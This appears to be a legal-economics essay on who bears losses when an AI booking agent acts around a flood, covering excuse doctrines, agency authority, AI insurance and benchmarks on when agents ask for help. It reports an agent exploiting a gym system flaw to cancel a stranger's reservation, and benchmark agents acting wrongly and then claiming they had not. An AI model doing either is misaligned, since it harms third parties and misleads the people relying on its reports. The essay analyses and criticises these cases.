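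The two parts of the superior risk bearer test conflict over the bad update. Only the provider can test an update before releasing it, so under the prevention part, the provider should bear the loss. But the provider may be unable to pay, and if it goes bankrupt, its customers still bear most of the loss. Xu and colleagues suggest dealing with common shocks separately, through limits on cover, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or public money.

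### Events that nobody will insure

In the printing machine example, the printer could extend a fire policy it already had. In *Commercial impracticability in contract law*, Trimarchi (1991) objected to the weight that Posner and Rosenfield gave to insurance. As Lando summarises Trimarchi's view, people can often insure against an accident such as a fire, but cannot usually buy reasonably priced cover against a sudden jump in production costs or a pandemic. An insurer has few past pandemics from which to estimate a premium, and if one happens, all the claims arrive at once.

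Asking which party could have bought insurance more cheaply does not help much if neither could have bought it. Trimarchi thought the main reason to release a promisor was to prevent the disruption caused by financial distress. On that view, a court would ask whom the loss would ruin. In the hotel example, this might favour a small organiser over a large provider, even though the organiser knew more about the venue. It might also favour a start-up provider that a single night's losses would bankrupt, since its collapse would disrupt all its other customers.

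Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024) take the objection further in *Excuse 2.0*, where they conclude that Posner and Rosenfield's factors do not apply in a crisis that hits the whole economy. Neither party can do much to avoid the loss, and insurers generally exclude such crises because paying all the claims would bankrupt them.

They also argue that uncertainty about the law can be useful in a crisis because it encourages people to share losses. Suppose a shop owes $100,000 in rent for a lockdown period, and both sides think a court is as likely to excuse the shop as to make it pay. They can avoid the risk by settling for about $50,000. If the shop has only $30,000 left, the landlord's claim is worth about $15,000 on average, so the landlord should be willing to accept much less. The party in more financial trouble gets better terms, and no court has to investigate anyone's finances. Such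 settlements might also help the economy recover by reducing bankruptcies.

Givati and colleagues support this with evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. New contract cases in the courts of 24 American states fell by about 39% in 2020, and almost half the retailers in one survey had received rent reductions. The researchers accept that many contracts would have been renegotiated anyway, and they do not claim that legal uncertainty reduced the number of lawsuits.

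Johnston disputes that the law was uncertain. He finds that courts hardly ever excused tenants under the general doctrines during the pandemic. When courts did release a party, it was because the contract had a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party. If both sides knew that the landlord would win, the tenant had little to bargain with, and landlords may have preferred a lower rent to an empty building. However, most of the settlements came before courts had ruled on many cases, and law firms were still giving conflicting advice in 2021, so Johnston's evidence is a better guide to what courts did than to what landlords and tenants expected.

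The argument for leaving court outcomes uncertain seems weaker for AI agents. A landlord and a tenant know each other and can work out a deal. A provider whose update has harmed thousands of customers would have to bargain with each of them over a few thousand dollars, and would probably rely on its standard terms instead. A provider that doesn't know what a court will make it pay will also find it harder to price a guarantee.

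### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Many businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", including defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, insurers had asked Verisk, the Insurance Services Office's parent company, for tools to deal with the new risk.

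One form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A broader form removes all three kinds of cover, according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer interviewed for that article had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms. According to Insurance News, the 2026 policy renewals should give the first real indication of how widely insurers will adopt them.

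These exclusions make little difference to the hotel example. The organiser has lost money on unused rooms, and a general liability policy probably wouldn't cover that even without the exclusions, because the loss is not an injury, damaged property or defamation. The exclusions matter more if an agent defames someone or causes physical damage.

The law firm Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. Older policies did not mention cyberattacks, which left coverage unclear. Insurers then added exclusions and began to sell separate cyber policies.

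Insurers already offer separate policies for AI. Armilla AI (2026), which sells insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, announced in January 2026 that its AI liability policy would cover up to $25 million per organisation, including losses from autonomous agents. Beinsure reports that the policy covers agents' incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and escalation errors, as well as financial losses from model errors. A general policy covering up to $5 million, by contrast, might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities, according to a broker cited in the Financial Times article *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*.

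A policy's value depends on what triggers a payment. The Financial Times reported that Armilla's policy would pay only if the AI performed worse than initially expected, for instance by giving correct information 85% of the time after starting at 95%. A single mistake would not be enough. An agent that makes a reasonable booking just before a flood has not got worse, so a policy with this trigger would not pay for the rooms. It might not pay for an overlooked flood notice either, if the agent had always overlooked one in ten. The wider cover that Beinsure describes seems more likely to include the overlooked notice, though an insurer would still have to agree that the agent's decision was incorrect.

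It can also be unclear which of several policies should pay. A booking error might be a cyber incident, a faulty technology service or a failure of the AI model. In February 2026, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer introduced a combined product for all three. Mixides (2026) reports in *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI* that the product includes rules agreed in advance for handling overlapping claims.

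### How to price an agent's mistakes

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims. Xu and colleagues point out that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet, so insurers need other evidence.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that Fortune (2025) profiled, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits. The auditors try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously, and the price of the insurance depends on how safe the system is. That pricing gives providers a reason to improve their agents before anyone suffers a loss.

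Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task separately, using the customer's circumstances and a log of the agent's actions. Their premium has two parts:

P = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95

Here θ is a markup and CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The second part pays for the capital an insurer needs to survive bad outcomes, and λ sets how much to charge for it.

In the hotel example, the expected loss is $24. The worst 5% of cases include the 0.2% in which the organiser loses $12,000, so the average loss among them is $480. With a markup of 20% and λ at 0.3, one of the values that Xu and colleagues test, the premium is $28.80 plus $144, or about $173. Neither the richer organiser, who would pay $27 to avoid the risk, nor the poorer one, who would pay $48, would buy the policy. If the insurer could pool the risk well enough to set λ at zero, the premium would be $28.80,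 and only the poorer organiser would buy it.

Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. At the highest value of λ they tested, the charge for bad outcomes raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

When everyone paid the same price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The customers who overpaid left, which raised the price for everyone else, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Pricing each task separately removed the subsidy and cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569.

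Those figures are less impressive than they look because Xu and colleagues used their own rules to calculate both the losses and the prices. Their reviewers accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels they checked, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses. On 5,000 real coding tasks, their risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

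They also limit the method to agents with a defined role, such as translation or compliance review, because an insurer can't compare the records of an agent that might do anything. A booking agent with a spending limit would probably qualify. But its log would show a large, irreversible payment, not the condition of the venue's drains.

### The cheaper insurer of the forty rooms

The organiser can deal with the flood risk more simply by buying event cancellation cover, which insurers have long sold. Insurers can pool the risk of floods at many venues, and the organiser can tell them where the conference is and whether it could move. To offer the same protection, the provider would have to collect this information for every booking, and it would attract customers who already suspected that they might have to cancel. If the agent did nothing wrong, the organiser therefore seems the cheaper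 insurer of the $12,000.

The $4,800 price rise is harder to insure, as Trimarchi's argument would suggest. It is also a smaller loss, and an organiser who books regularly will sometimes gain when prices fall overnight. Both points add to the case for leaving the loss with the organiser, unless the provider has guaranteed a price.

The provider is the better insurer against its agent's mistakes. It knows how often they happen, it can pay for an audit, and it can spread the cost across all its customers. An organiser would find it hard to buy insurance against faults in software they cannot inspect.

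The provider still needs protection from an error that affects everyone at once. It could promise to pay each customer up to $12,000, but no more than $5 million for any one error. If an error cost 100 customers $12,000 each, the provider would pay the full $1.2 million. If it cost all 10,000 customers that much, they would get $500 each. A customer comparing two providers should therefore check the limit per error as well as the limit per claim.

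## Whether the agent may depart from the instruction

Suppose the organiser has bought event cancellation cover, and the provider has promised to pay for its agent's mistakes. These arrangements settle who will pay most of the flood's possible costs. But the agent, which has just read about the flood at 2 a.m., still has to decide whether to book the rooms, wait or do something else.

### What excuse does not permit

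Excuse removes a duty without granting any new power. After fire destroyed the Surrey music hall, the court released the owners from providing it, but that did not entitle them to hire another hall across London and charge the promoters for it. Similarly, a provider excused from a promise to book 40 rooms would owe nothing for leaving them unbooked, but it could not spend the organiser's $12,000 at a different hotel.

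An agent's power to spend someone else's money comes from authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's own words or conduct that the principal wants it to act that way. This authority does not depend on who could insure against a flood more cheaply, so even a provider that has guaranteed to cover every loss needs the organiser's consent before its agent books somewhere else.

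A change of circumstances can also end an agent's authority, as the example of the human booking agent showed. Like excuse, this rule gives the agent no new authority. If an agent is unsure whether the flood ended its authority, either booking or waiting could be a mistake, and asking the organiser avoids both risks.

Some deviations need more authority than others. If the agent waits, it spends nothing, and the organiser can still book in the morning, though at a higher price. Substituting another action means spending money in a way the organiser never approved. Suppose the hotel also sells a refundable rate of $340 a room. Booking at that rate would cost $1,600 more if the conference goes ahead and nothing if the organiser cancels. This organiser said $300, so an agent that pays $340 is guessing what the organiser would have said, even though many organisers would probably be delighted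 with the refundable rate after a flood.

### Should the party who bears the loss decide?

One could reconnect the two questions by arguing that whoever bears the loss should make the choice, because that party has the best reason to weigh the costs properly. In the hotel example, that is usually the organiser, so the agent should wake them up.

The argument works well when one party bears the cost of both possible mistakes, as the organiser does with the unused rooms and the higher price. The organiser has no reason to favour one mistake over the other, and also knows things the agent doesn't, such as whether the speakers could travel to another city and how badly a $12,000 loss would hurt.

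Letting the party that bears the risk decide works much less well when that party bears only one of the costs. An insurer that covers unused rooms but not price rises would always tell the agent to wait, even if cancellation was very unlikely. A provider that had guaranteed the $300 price would tell the agent to book at once. Fire insurers bear the loss when a house burns down, but they set conditions and charge a premium rather than decide whether the owner may fry chips. Bearing a loss is a good reason to have some say over precautions, but a weak reason to control the whole decision.

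The argument also depends on the right person being able to decide in time. The organiser may have switched off their phone, or may answer but not know whether the conference can move. Being asked is a burden too, since people delegate tasks so that they don't have to deal with them.

Even a clear answer may settle only what to do and not who pays, as in the case of the wheat ship.

### When the principal is out of reach

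Agency law has a rule for emergencies, which California made a statute in 1872. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions* allows an agent to disobey when doing so is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and there is no time to communicate. Montana adopted nearly the same words in 1895, which appear in the Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013). Both statutes limit the power to the subject of the agency, so a booking agent could not use it to rearrange the organiser's investments.

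Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* states the rule more generally. If unforeseen circumstances arise and it is impracticable to contact the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the principal, even if the act would normally need the principal's specific permission. Unlike the statutes, this version requires the threat of a substantial loss, but it does not require the benefit to be clear.

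Courts have kept this power within limits. In the Arkansas case *A. V. Wills & Sons v. Irby* (1923), a foreman hired an undertaker after an accident killed a worker. The court accepted that the person in charge may act for a distant employer when an injury is extremely urgent. It held that this rule did not cover a worker who had died, so the employer did not have to pay the undertaker unless it had approved the arrangement afterwards. *Extent Of Agent's Authority Part 5*, an old treatise passage from Chest of Books, gives another limit. Someone hired to drive livestock may not sell the animals even if they become footsore and cannot travel. This may be because selling them would replace the owner's plan, while resting or feeding them would protect it, although the passage does not give this reason.

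Some legal systems go further and let an emergency create authority where there was none, under a doctrine called agency of necessity. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters describes the doctrine as rare and subject to four criteria, because it can bind people who never agreed to anything. *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* finds little in common among the cases, which range from commercial agents with formal contracts to strangers who step in without consent. The doctrine would therefore be a weak basis for a new rule about software.

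The ordinary emergency rule is more useful for the hotel example, at least as a guide to what a customer could reasonably expect. At 2 a.m. the agent has four hours before the price rises, so it has time to contact the organiser. It should try whatever means are likely to work, probably a phone call rather than an email.

If nobody answers, the agent has to consider whether waiting is clearly in the organiser's interest. It would be if the conference was next week and the venue had announced that it would stay shut for months, but not if the notice mentioned an inch of water in a basement. Suppose the agent puts the chance of cancellation at 40%. Waiting then costs less on average, as the figures below show, but the agent could hardly call it clearly better when there is a 60% chance that it will turn out to have been a mistake.

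Booking the refundable rate seems to fit emergency authority better than waiting does. It removes the risk of losing $12,000, costs at most $1,600 more, and keeps the rooms in case the conference goes ahead. It is closer to resting the livestock than to selling them. If the emergency rule did cover it, the organiser would bear the extra cost, as with any authorised expense.

### What booking, waiting and asking would cost

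Comparing the costs of the possible mistakes can help determine when a deviation is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish that the agent has authority to deviate. The calculation here is illustrative and does not come from a court or a statute. It omits the refundable rate, which most hotels may not offer at that hour.

Let p be the probability that the organiser will cancel the conference. If the agent books and the organiser cancels, the organiser loses $12,000, so booking has an expected cost of 12,000p. If the agent waits and the conference goes ahead, the organiser pays $4,800 extra, so waiting has an expected cost of 4,800(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 2/7, or about 29%. The agent should book if p is lower than that and wait if it is higher.

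Now suppose the agent can phone the organiser. The interruption costs the organiser $100, and there is an even chance that a correct answer arrives in time. Otherwise, the organiser sleeps through the call or doesn't know what will happen, and the agent chooses the cheaper of booking and waiting.

| Chance of cancellation | Book now | Wait | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $24 | $4,790 | $112 |
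| 1% | $120 | $4,752 | $160 |
| 10% | $1,200 | $4,320 | $700 |
| 40% | $4,800 | $2,880 | $1,540 |
| 90% | $10,800 | $480 | $340 |

At 40%, asking costs $100 plus half of $2,880, or $1,540, which is by far the cheapest choice. At 1%, asking costs $100 plus half of $120, or $160, so the agent should book without asking. The first row shows an ordinary night with no flood, when the chance of cancellation is the 1 in 500 used earlier. An agent that phoned the organiser on such a night would cost them $88 more than one that just booked.

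Asking is the cheapest choice whenever booking and waiting would each cost more than $200, which is the case for any chance of cancellation between about 1.7% and 95.8%. This range matters because the agent will rarely have a good estimate of p. To choose between booking and waiting, it has to judge whether the probability is above or below 29%, and a short notice about a flood may not be enough for that. It only needs to see that the conference is in real doubt to know that it should ask.

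DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule in *Act or Escalate?* for any task that an AI agent can pass to a human. If asking costs c and a wrong action costs w, the agent should ask when its chance of being right falls below 1 − c/w. With a $100 question and a $12,000 mistake, the threshold is 99.2%, so the agent should ask before booking if the chance of cancellation is above 0.8%.

The hotel threshold is twice as high because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the human always resolves the matter, whereas the organiser does so only half the time. At a 1% chance of cancellation, the agent would ask under their rule but book under the hotel calculation. An agent should therefore ask less readily when its principal is hard to reach, even if the stakes are the same.

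DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that the expected cost rises if the agent consistently overestimates its own accuracy, because it then acts too often, or consistently underestimates it, because it then asks too often.

### How well agents judge when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions people had actually made. In one task, the model predicted whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking. The experimenters usually told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in such cases. The model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the decision to a human.

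All the models asked less often when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy at which they switched from mostly asking to mostly acting varied widely. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask at 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B tended to ask more than half the time even when the accuracy was close to 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less likely to ask than smaller ones. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

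Telling a model how bad a mistake would be sometimes helped. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a question, the model should act without asking only when it is more than 75% confident. GPT-5-mini made the better choice 64.7% of the time without this information, 75.8% with it, and 87.1% when it also had more room to reason. A small Qwen model barely improved from the information alone. After training on worked examples of how to weigh a mistake against a question, it chose correctly almost every time, including on a kind of task it had not trained on.

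The experimenters gave the trained model the probability it needed, which was a great advantage over a booking agent. When they withheld the probability, the model invented a figure, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. The experiment suggests that models can learn to apply the rule, but it is weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance that a flooded venue will reopen. Most of the models were also small or fairly old by 2026 standards.

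*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the flood case. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do as it is told. In the other, one changed detail makes the action wrong, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

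The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models were right in 80.6% of cases where they should have acted but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Models released after May 2026 may do better. However, the tested models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping, so general progress may not be enough to fix this.

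In some tasks, as with the flood, the agent could discover the problem only while working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after receiving information that should have stopped it. The agents also refused about as often when a task would change something (63% of cases) as when they only had to report information (62%). An agent with that pattern would be about as willing to make a non-refundable payment as to look up a price.

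The order of the agent's actions also matters. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have held back, it took the wrong action and then claimed it had not. An organiser who woke to a message saying the agent had held off would have no reason to call the hotel, and might lose any chance to cancel.

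Two models with similar overall scores can also suit different customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same overall, but Gemini was right more often when it should have acted (90.5% against 76.5%), and Opus was right more often when it should have held back (79.0% against 65.4%). Gemini therefore looks better for making a thousand cheap restaurant bookings, and Opus for making a large payment on the night of a flood.

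The organiser needs the agent not only to hold back but also to ask a useful question. Coding agents can already ask questions. Claude Code, for example, has a tool for asking the user questions, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such tools well. They removed or muddled several pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about something that was really missing.

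With all the information, the models solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved between 4% and 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it found 61% of the gaps and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 asked equally relevant questions but found only 23% of the gaps.

These scores probably exaggerate how badly an agent would handle the hotel booking. Each task had three to five gaps, and an agent failed if it missed any of them, whereas the organiser has to answer only one question. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that an agent could hardly ever solve by guessing. But a contradiction in a database is arguably easier to spot than the connection between a flood notice and a list of hotel rooms.

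Many of the gaps became visible only after the work began. When Trinh and colleagues made Opus 4.6 ask its questions based only on the description of the database task, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, an agent that asks all its questions in the evening would miss a flood that happens that night.

An agent can also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a long task. Answers about the goal lost nearly all their value once the agent had done 10% of the work, while answers about inputs kept some value until about halfway. Whether the organiser still wants the rooms is a question about the goal, but the answer would keep most of its value until the agent pays, however much searching it has done, because paying matters far more than any other step in a booking.

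Training can improve agents' judgement about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for relevant questions that uncovered gaps, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. The agent in *CLEAT* (October 2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and in about 84% of all cases it correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarifying. Those vague instructions were vague from the start, whereas "Book 40 rooms tonight at $300" is clear and became doubtful only because of an event elsewhere.

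### What liability would encourage providers to build

If providers can train their agents to ask more or less readily, the law may influence which they choose. Suppose the organiser's phone is off, so the agent can only book or wait, and the provider cares only about what it might have to pay. The two liability rules that follow are invented for this example and deliberately simple.

Under the first rule, the provider pays only for losses caused by its agent's deviations from the instruction. The agent will always book, because the provider owes nothing when the agent books as instructed. If the chance of cancellation is 40%, the expected cost is $4,800 for booking and $2,880 for waiting, so the rule wastes $1,920 on average.

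Under the second rule, the provider pays only when its agent follows an instruction literally and the result is a loss, so its agent will wait at the first sign of trouble. If the chance of cancellation is 10%, the expected cost is $4,320 for waiting and $1,200 for booking, so waiting wastes $3,120. The organiser bears the waste under both rules, and a provider would have little reason to find out how serious the flood was.

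A provider that paid for both kinds of loss would want its agent to make the cheaper choice every time. But at a 40% chance of cancellation, it would still pay $2,880 on average, even if its agent chose as well as anyone could. It would have to charge more to cover this, and the organiser can probably insure against a flooded venue more cheaply.

The provider could instead pay only when its agent made the choice with the higher expected cost, given the information it had. To avoid liability, the agent would then have to wait when the chance of cancellation was 40% and book when it was 10%, and the provider would owe nothing for bad luck. Hindsight bias could distort a court's view of that choice, but the court would often need to decide only whether the chance of cancellation was clearly above or below 29%.

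Current law in the United States is probably closer to this last rule. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay without proof of carelessness if they see the technology as socially useful. Claimants would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks even liability limited to negligence could push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, adds that a court need not understand how a system works to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that may be enough. No similarly clear rule applies to an agent that makes a booking after a flood, unless the industry develops standards for when an agent has to stop.

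If the organiser is reachable, a provider that had to pay for both kinds of mistake would have its agent ask before every booking, because the answer might save the provider money and the customer bears the $100 cost of the interruption. On ordinary nights that would waste $88 a booking, or $880,000 over 10,000 bookings. Doctors who order unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit have a similar incentive. Competition would limit the excessive asking, because customers would drop an agent that kept waking them up. But customers can easily count the pointless calls and may never learn about the useful ones, so competition could also push agents towards asking too little.

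### When a stranger bears the cost

So far the costs have all fallen on the organiser, the provider or their insurers. A case from Australia shows how an agent can help its principal by moving a loss to someone unconnected to the task. A man in Melbourne was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model run errands. This happened in April 2026, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which draws on a BBC report.

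Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man asked an agent to book him into a popular fitness class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. The man was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether he could move up. The agent discovered that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed the person in first place.

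This moved the man from fourth to third in the queue, according to Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

Some accounts say the agent pushed someone out of the class, but the more detailed ones describe a waiting list. The story seems to rest on the man's own account of what his agent did, and A1.ro reports that he later deleted his blog post about it without explaining why. The story is therefore better as an illustration than as evidence of how often such things happen.

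The agent's action would have been justified if only the man's own gains and losses counted, because he gained a place in the queue and lost nothing. But he had only asked whether moving up was possible, so he had not authorised a cancellation. Even a direct order would not have justified it, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. As Riedl and Desai put it, the principal's authority "never supersedes the law".

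The emergency rule would not have applied either, because it is meant to protect a principal from loss when there is no time to ask, and this man was exchanging messages with the agent at the time. If whoever bears the loss should decide, the decision belonged to the stranger, whom the agent had no way of consulting. An agent that can't consult the person who would bear the loss from its plan should choose a plan that causes that person no loss.

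The superior risk bearer test is of little help to the stranger, who had no contract with the man or the companies behind his agent. The supplier of the gym's booking software could probably have prevented the problem most cheaply, by checking that each cancellation came from the person who made the booking. That might be a reason to make the supplier share the cost, but it would not permit the agent to exploit the missing check.

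A provider that is liable only to its own customers has no financial reason to stop an agent from doing this, since the customer benefits. Only liability to outsiders would give it one, and it can be hard to say who should be liable. In the Melbourne case, one company made the model, volunteers and others could modify the open-source program, and the user had set it up himself.

Suppose the hotel's system had the same flaw as the gym's on the night of the flood, so the agent could cancel other guests' bookings to keep 40 rooms available at $300 until the organiser woke up. This might lower the total cost, saving the organiser $4,800 and costing the other guests only $1,000 between them. The agent would still have no right to do it, because the organiser cannot authorise an agent to cancel bookings that belong to other guests.

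## Case-by-case test, fixed rule or written terms

After a loss, a court has time to collect evidence and decide who was the superior risk bearer, but an organiser and a provider have to plan beforehand. They might prefer a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time, or written terms that settle who bears the cost before the agent starts work. Whether either would be an improvement depends partly on how well the superior risk bearer test works for ordinary commercial contracts, which scholars have debated for almost fifty years.

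### What firms write in their contracts

Posner and Rosenfield's theory predicts that, if firms gain by giving each risk to whoever can carry it more cheaply, firms with good lawyers will write contracts that do so. In *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, Benoliel (2020) examined 1,926 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He expected most firms to avoid the superior risk bearer test because it would be expensive to use and its results would be uncertain, and most did.

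Shawn Bayern, a law professor who reviewed the study for Jotwell, reports that most of the contracts left the ordinary doctrines of excuse in place. Of those that did change them, none used the superior risk bearer formulation and few seemed consistent with it. Bayern concludes that sophisticated firms seem happy with the traditional rule, even though it is vague.

The contracts that kept the ordinary doctrines are weak evidence against the theory. A firm might leave out a clause because it likes those doctrines, or because negotiating about an unlikely event would cost more than the clause was worth. Posner and Rosenfield's argument for a default rule assumes that firms often leave gaps for the second reason. It is also unsurprising that no contract told a court to look for the superior risk bearer, because two firms that know which of them can insure a warehouse more cheaply can name that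 firm in the contract.

The clauses that firms did write are a bigger problem for the theory. These firms had already paid for the drafting and still seldom divided the risks as Posner and Rosenfield predicted. But an outsider may misjudge whether a clause fits the theory, because the text of a contract rarely shows which side could have insured more cheaply.

Camero suggests that firms might allocate risks badly because they follow industry custom, ignore evidence that contradicts their first impression of a risk, or accept a likely loss now in the hope of profitable contracts later. Bruce, who otherwise supports the test, adds that the party who knows more about a risk often has more bargaining power and uses it to push the risk onto the other side. A court could improve on a contract that reflects a mistake or a lack of information, but it would have no reason to overrule a firm that knowingly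 accepted a likely loss to win future business.

Bayern's more basic objection is that there is no reason to assume rational parties concentrate on reducing the cost of remote risks. A firm might, for example, want the same clause in all its contracts so that its staff have to learn only one. Posner and Rosenfield could count the effort of learning several clauses as another cost to minimise. But if any preference can count as a cost, the theory fits almost any clause and no longer predicts which one the parties will choose.

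### Whether a court has ever applied the test

Johnston claims that no judicial opinion has ever applied Posner and Rosenfield's test. Two well-known opinions come close.

In the wheat ship case, Judge Wright compared the parties' ability to insure, but this was only one of his reasons, and he left out much of what a full comparison would need. *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy* criticises the opinion for not discussing the broader politics of the crisis, which a judge would have to consider to estimate how likely a closure had been.

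Richard Posner himself wrote the other opinion, *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986), after becoming a federal appeals judge. NIPSCO, an Indiana electric utility, had agreed in 1978 to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from a mine in Wyoming. The contract set a minimum price of $24 a ton and allowed increases, and by 1985 the price had reached $44. State regulators then told NIPSCO to buy electricity from other utilities whenever that was cheaper than generating its own. NIPSCO could no longer expect to pass the cost of the coal on to its customers, so it stopped taking deliveries and asked a court to excuse it from the contract. A jury awarded the mine's owner, Carbon County, $181 million.

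Posner described impossibility, impracticability and frustration as "doctrines for shifting risk to the party better able to bear it", meaning the party better able to prevent the loss or insure against it. In his example, a farmer sells a crop in advance to a grain elevator, a business that buys and stores grain, and then loses the crop to blight. The farmer had every incentive to avoid the blight, so it was probably unavoidable. The elevator is the better insurer because it buys from many farmers, and blight will not strike all of them in the same season. Courts ordinarily excuse the farmer, which is consistent with the test. Posner explained *Krell v Henry* similarly, arguing that the owner could let his rooms again for the new coronation date.

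However, Posner refused to excuse NIPSCO because the contract had already assigned the risk, and he did not compare the two companies' ability to insure. A fixed price puts the risk of a rising market on the seller and the risk of a falling market on the buyer, and the minimum price in NIPSCO's contract made this even clearer.

Both opinions are consistent with Johnston's claim if applying the test means deciding a case by comparing who could have prevented or insured against the loss. A defender of the test could reply that checking the contract is its first step, so Posner did apply it and had no need to go further. Two opinions can't prove a claim about every case, but they do show that judges have taken the idea seriously, and Posner's court used it to explain all three doctrines.

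Posner's opinion also separates what a party should do from what it should pay. He thought it was efficient for NIPSCO to stop buying coal it did not need, because the coal now cost more to mine than it was worth. NIPSCO still owed damages because it had accepted the risk of a falling market.

### What a judge would have to find out

According to Bayern, Melvin Eisenberg, another contract scholar, believes the test would probably be impossible to administer. Johnston notes that Benoliel lists eight factors a court might have to consider, and that even this list is incomplete. Sykes also doubts whether courts know enough to set the right threshold for excuse.

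A defender could answer that mistakes matter least in the cases that are hardest to decide. If one party can bear a risk for $1,000 and the other for $1,010, choosing the wrong one wastes only $10. A mistake can waste a lot only if one party has a large advantage, as with the grain elevator, and a judge is more likely to notice a large advantage.

This reply leaves out the cost of the dispute, which may be highest in close cases because both sides think they can win. In the hotel example, moving the flood risk from an organiser with $15,000 to a large provider saved $14 a booking. Suppose one booking in 500 leads to a dispute and the two sides together spend $10,000 on it. Disputes then cost an average of $20 a booking, more than the test could save even if courts never made a mistake.

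Eric Posner, in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades* (2003), argues that the problem extends to economic models of contract law in general. Simple models give definite answers but omit important factors, and their predictions are often false. Adding those factors makes the answer depend on quantities nobody can measure in practice, or requires too much of courts. He does not claim that some other approach is better, but he doubts that economics has much more to offer.

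One of his examples is the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. Under this rule, a customer whose goods arrive late can recover only an ordinary loss, unless they told the carrier beforehand that more was at stake. Economists praised the rule because it gives customers with valuable shipments a reason to say so, and the carrier can then take more care. But making carriers pay every customer's actual loss would also encourage customers to share information, because carriers would charge more and customers with little at stake would speak up to get a lower price. The better rule depends on which customers can identify themselves more easily, which a court is unlikely to know.

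The same difficulty affects the rule suggested earlier for a missed flood notice, under which the provider pays if the organiser mentioned the venue. That rule encourages organisers with a lot at stake to explain what the rooms are for. If the provider had to pay in every case, it could instead offer a discount to customers who said that nothing depended on the booking. If the agent asked every customer what the booking was for, the provider would learn this under either rule, and the choice between them would matter less.

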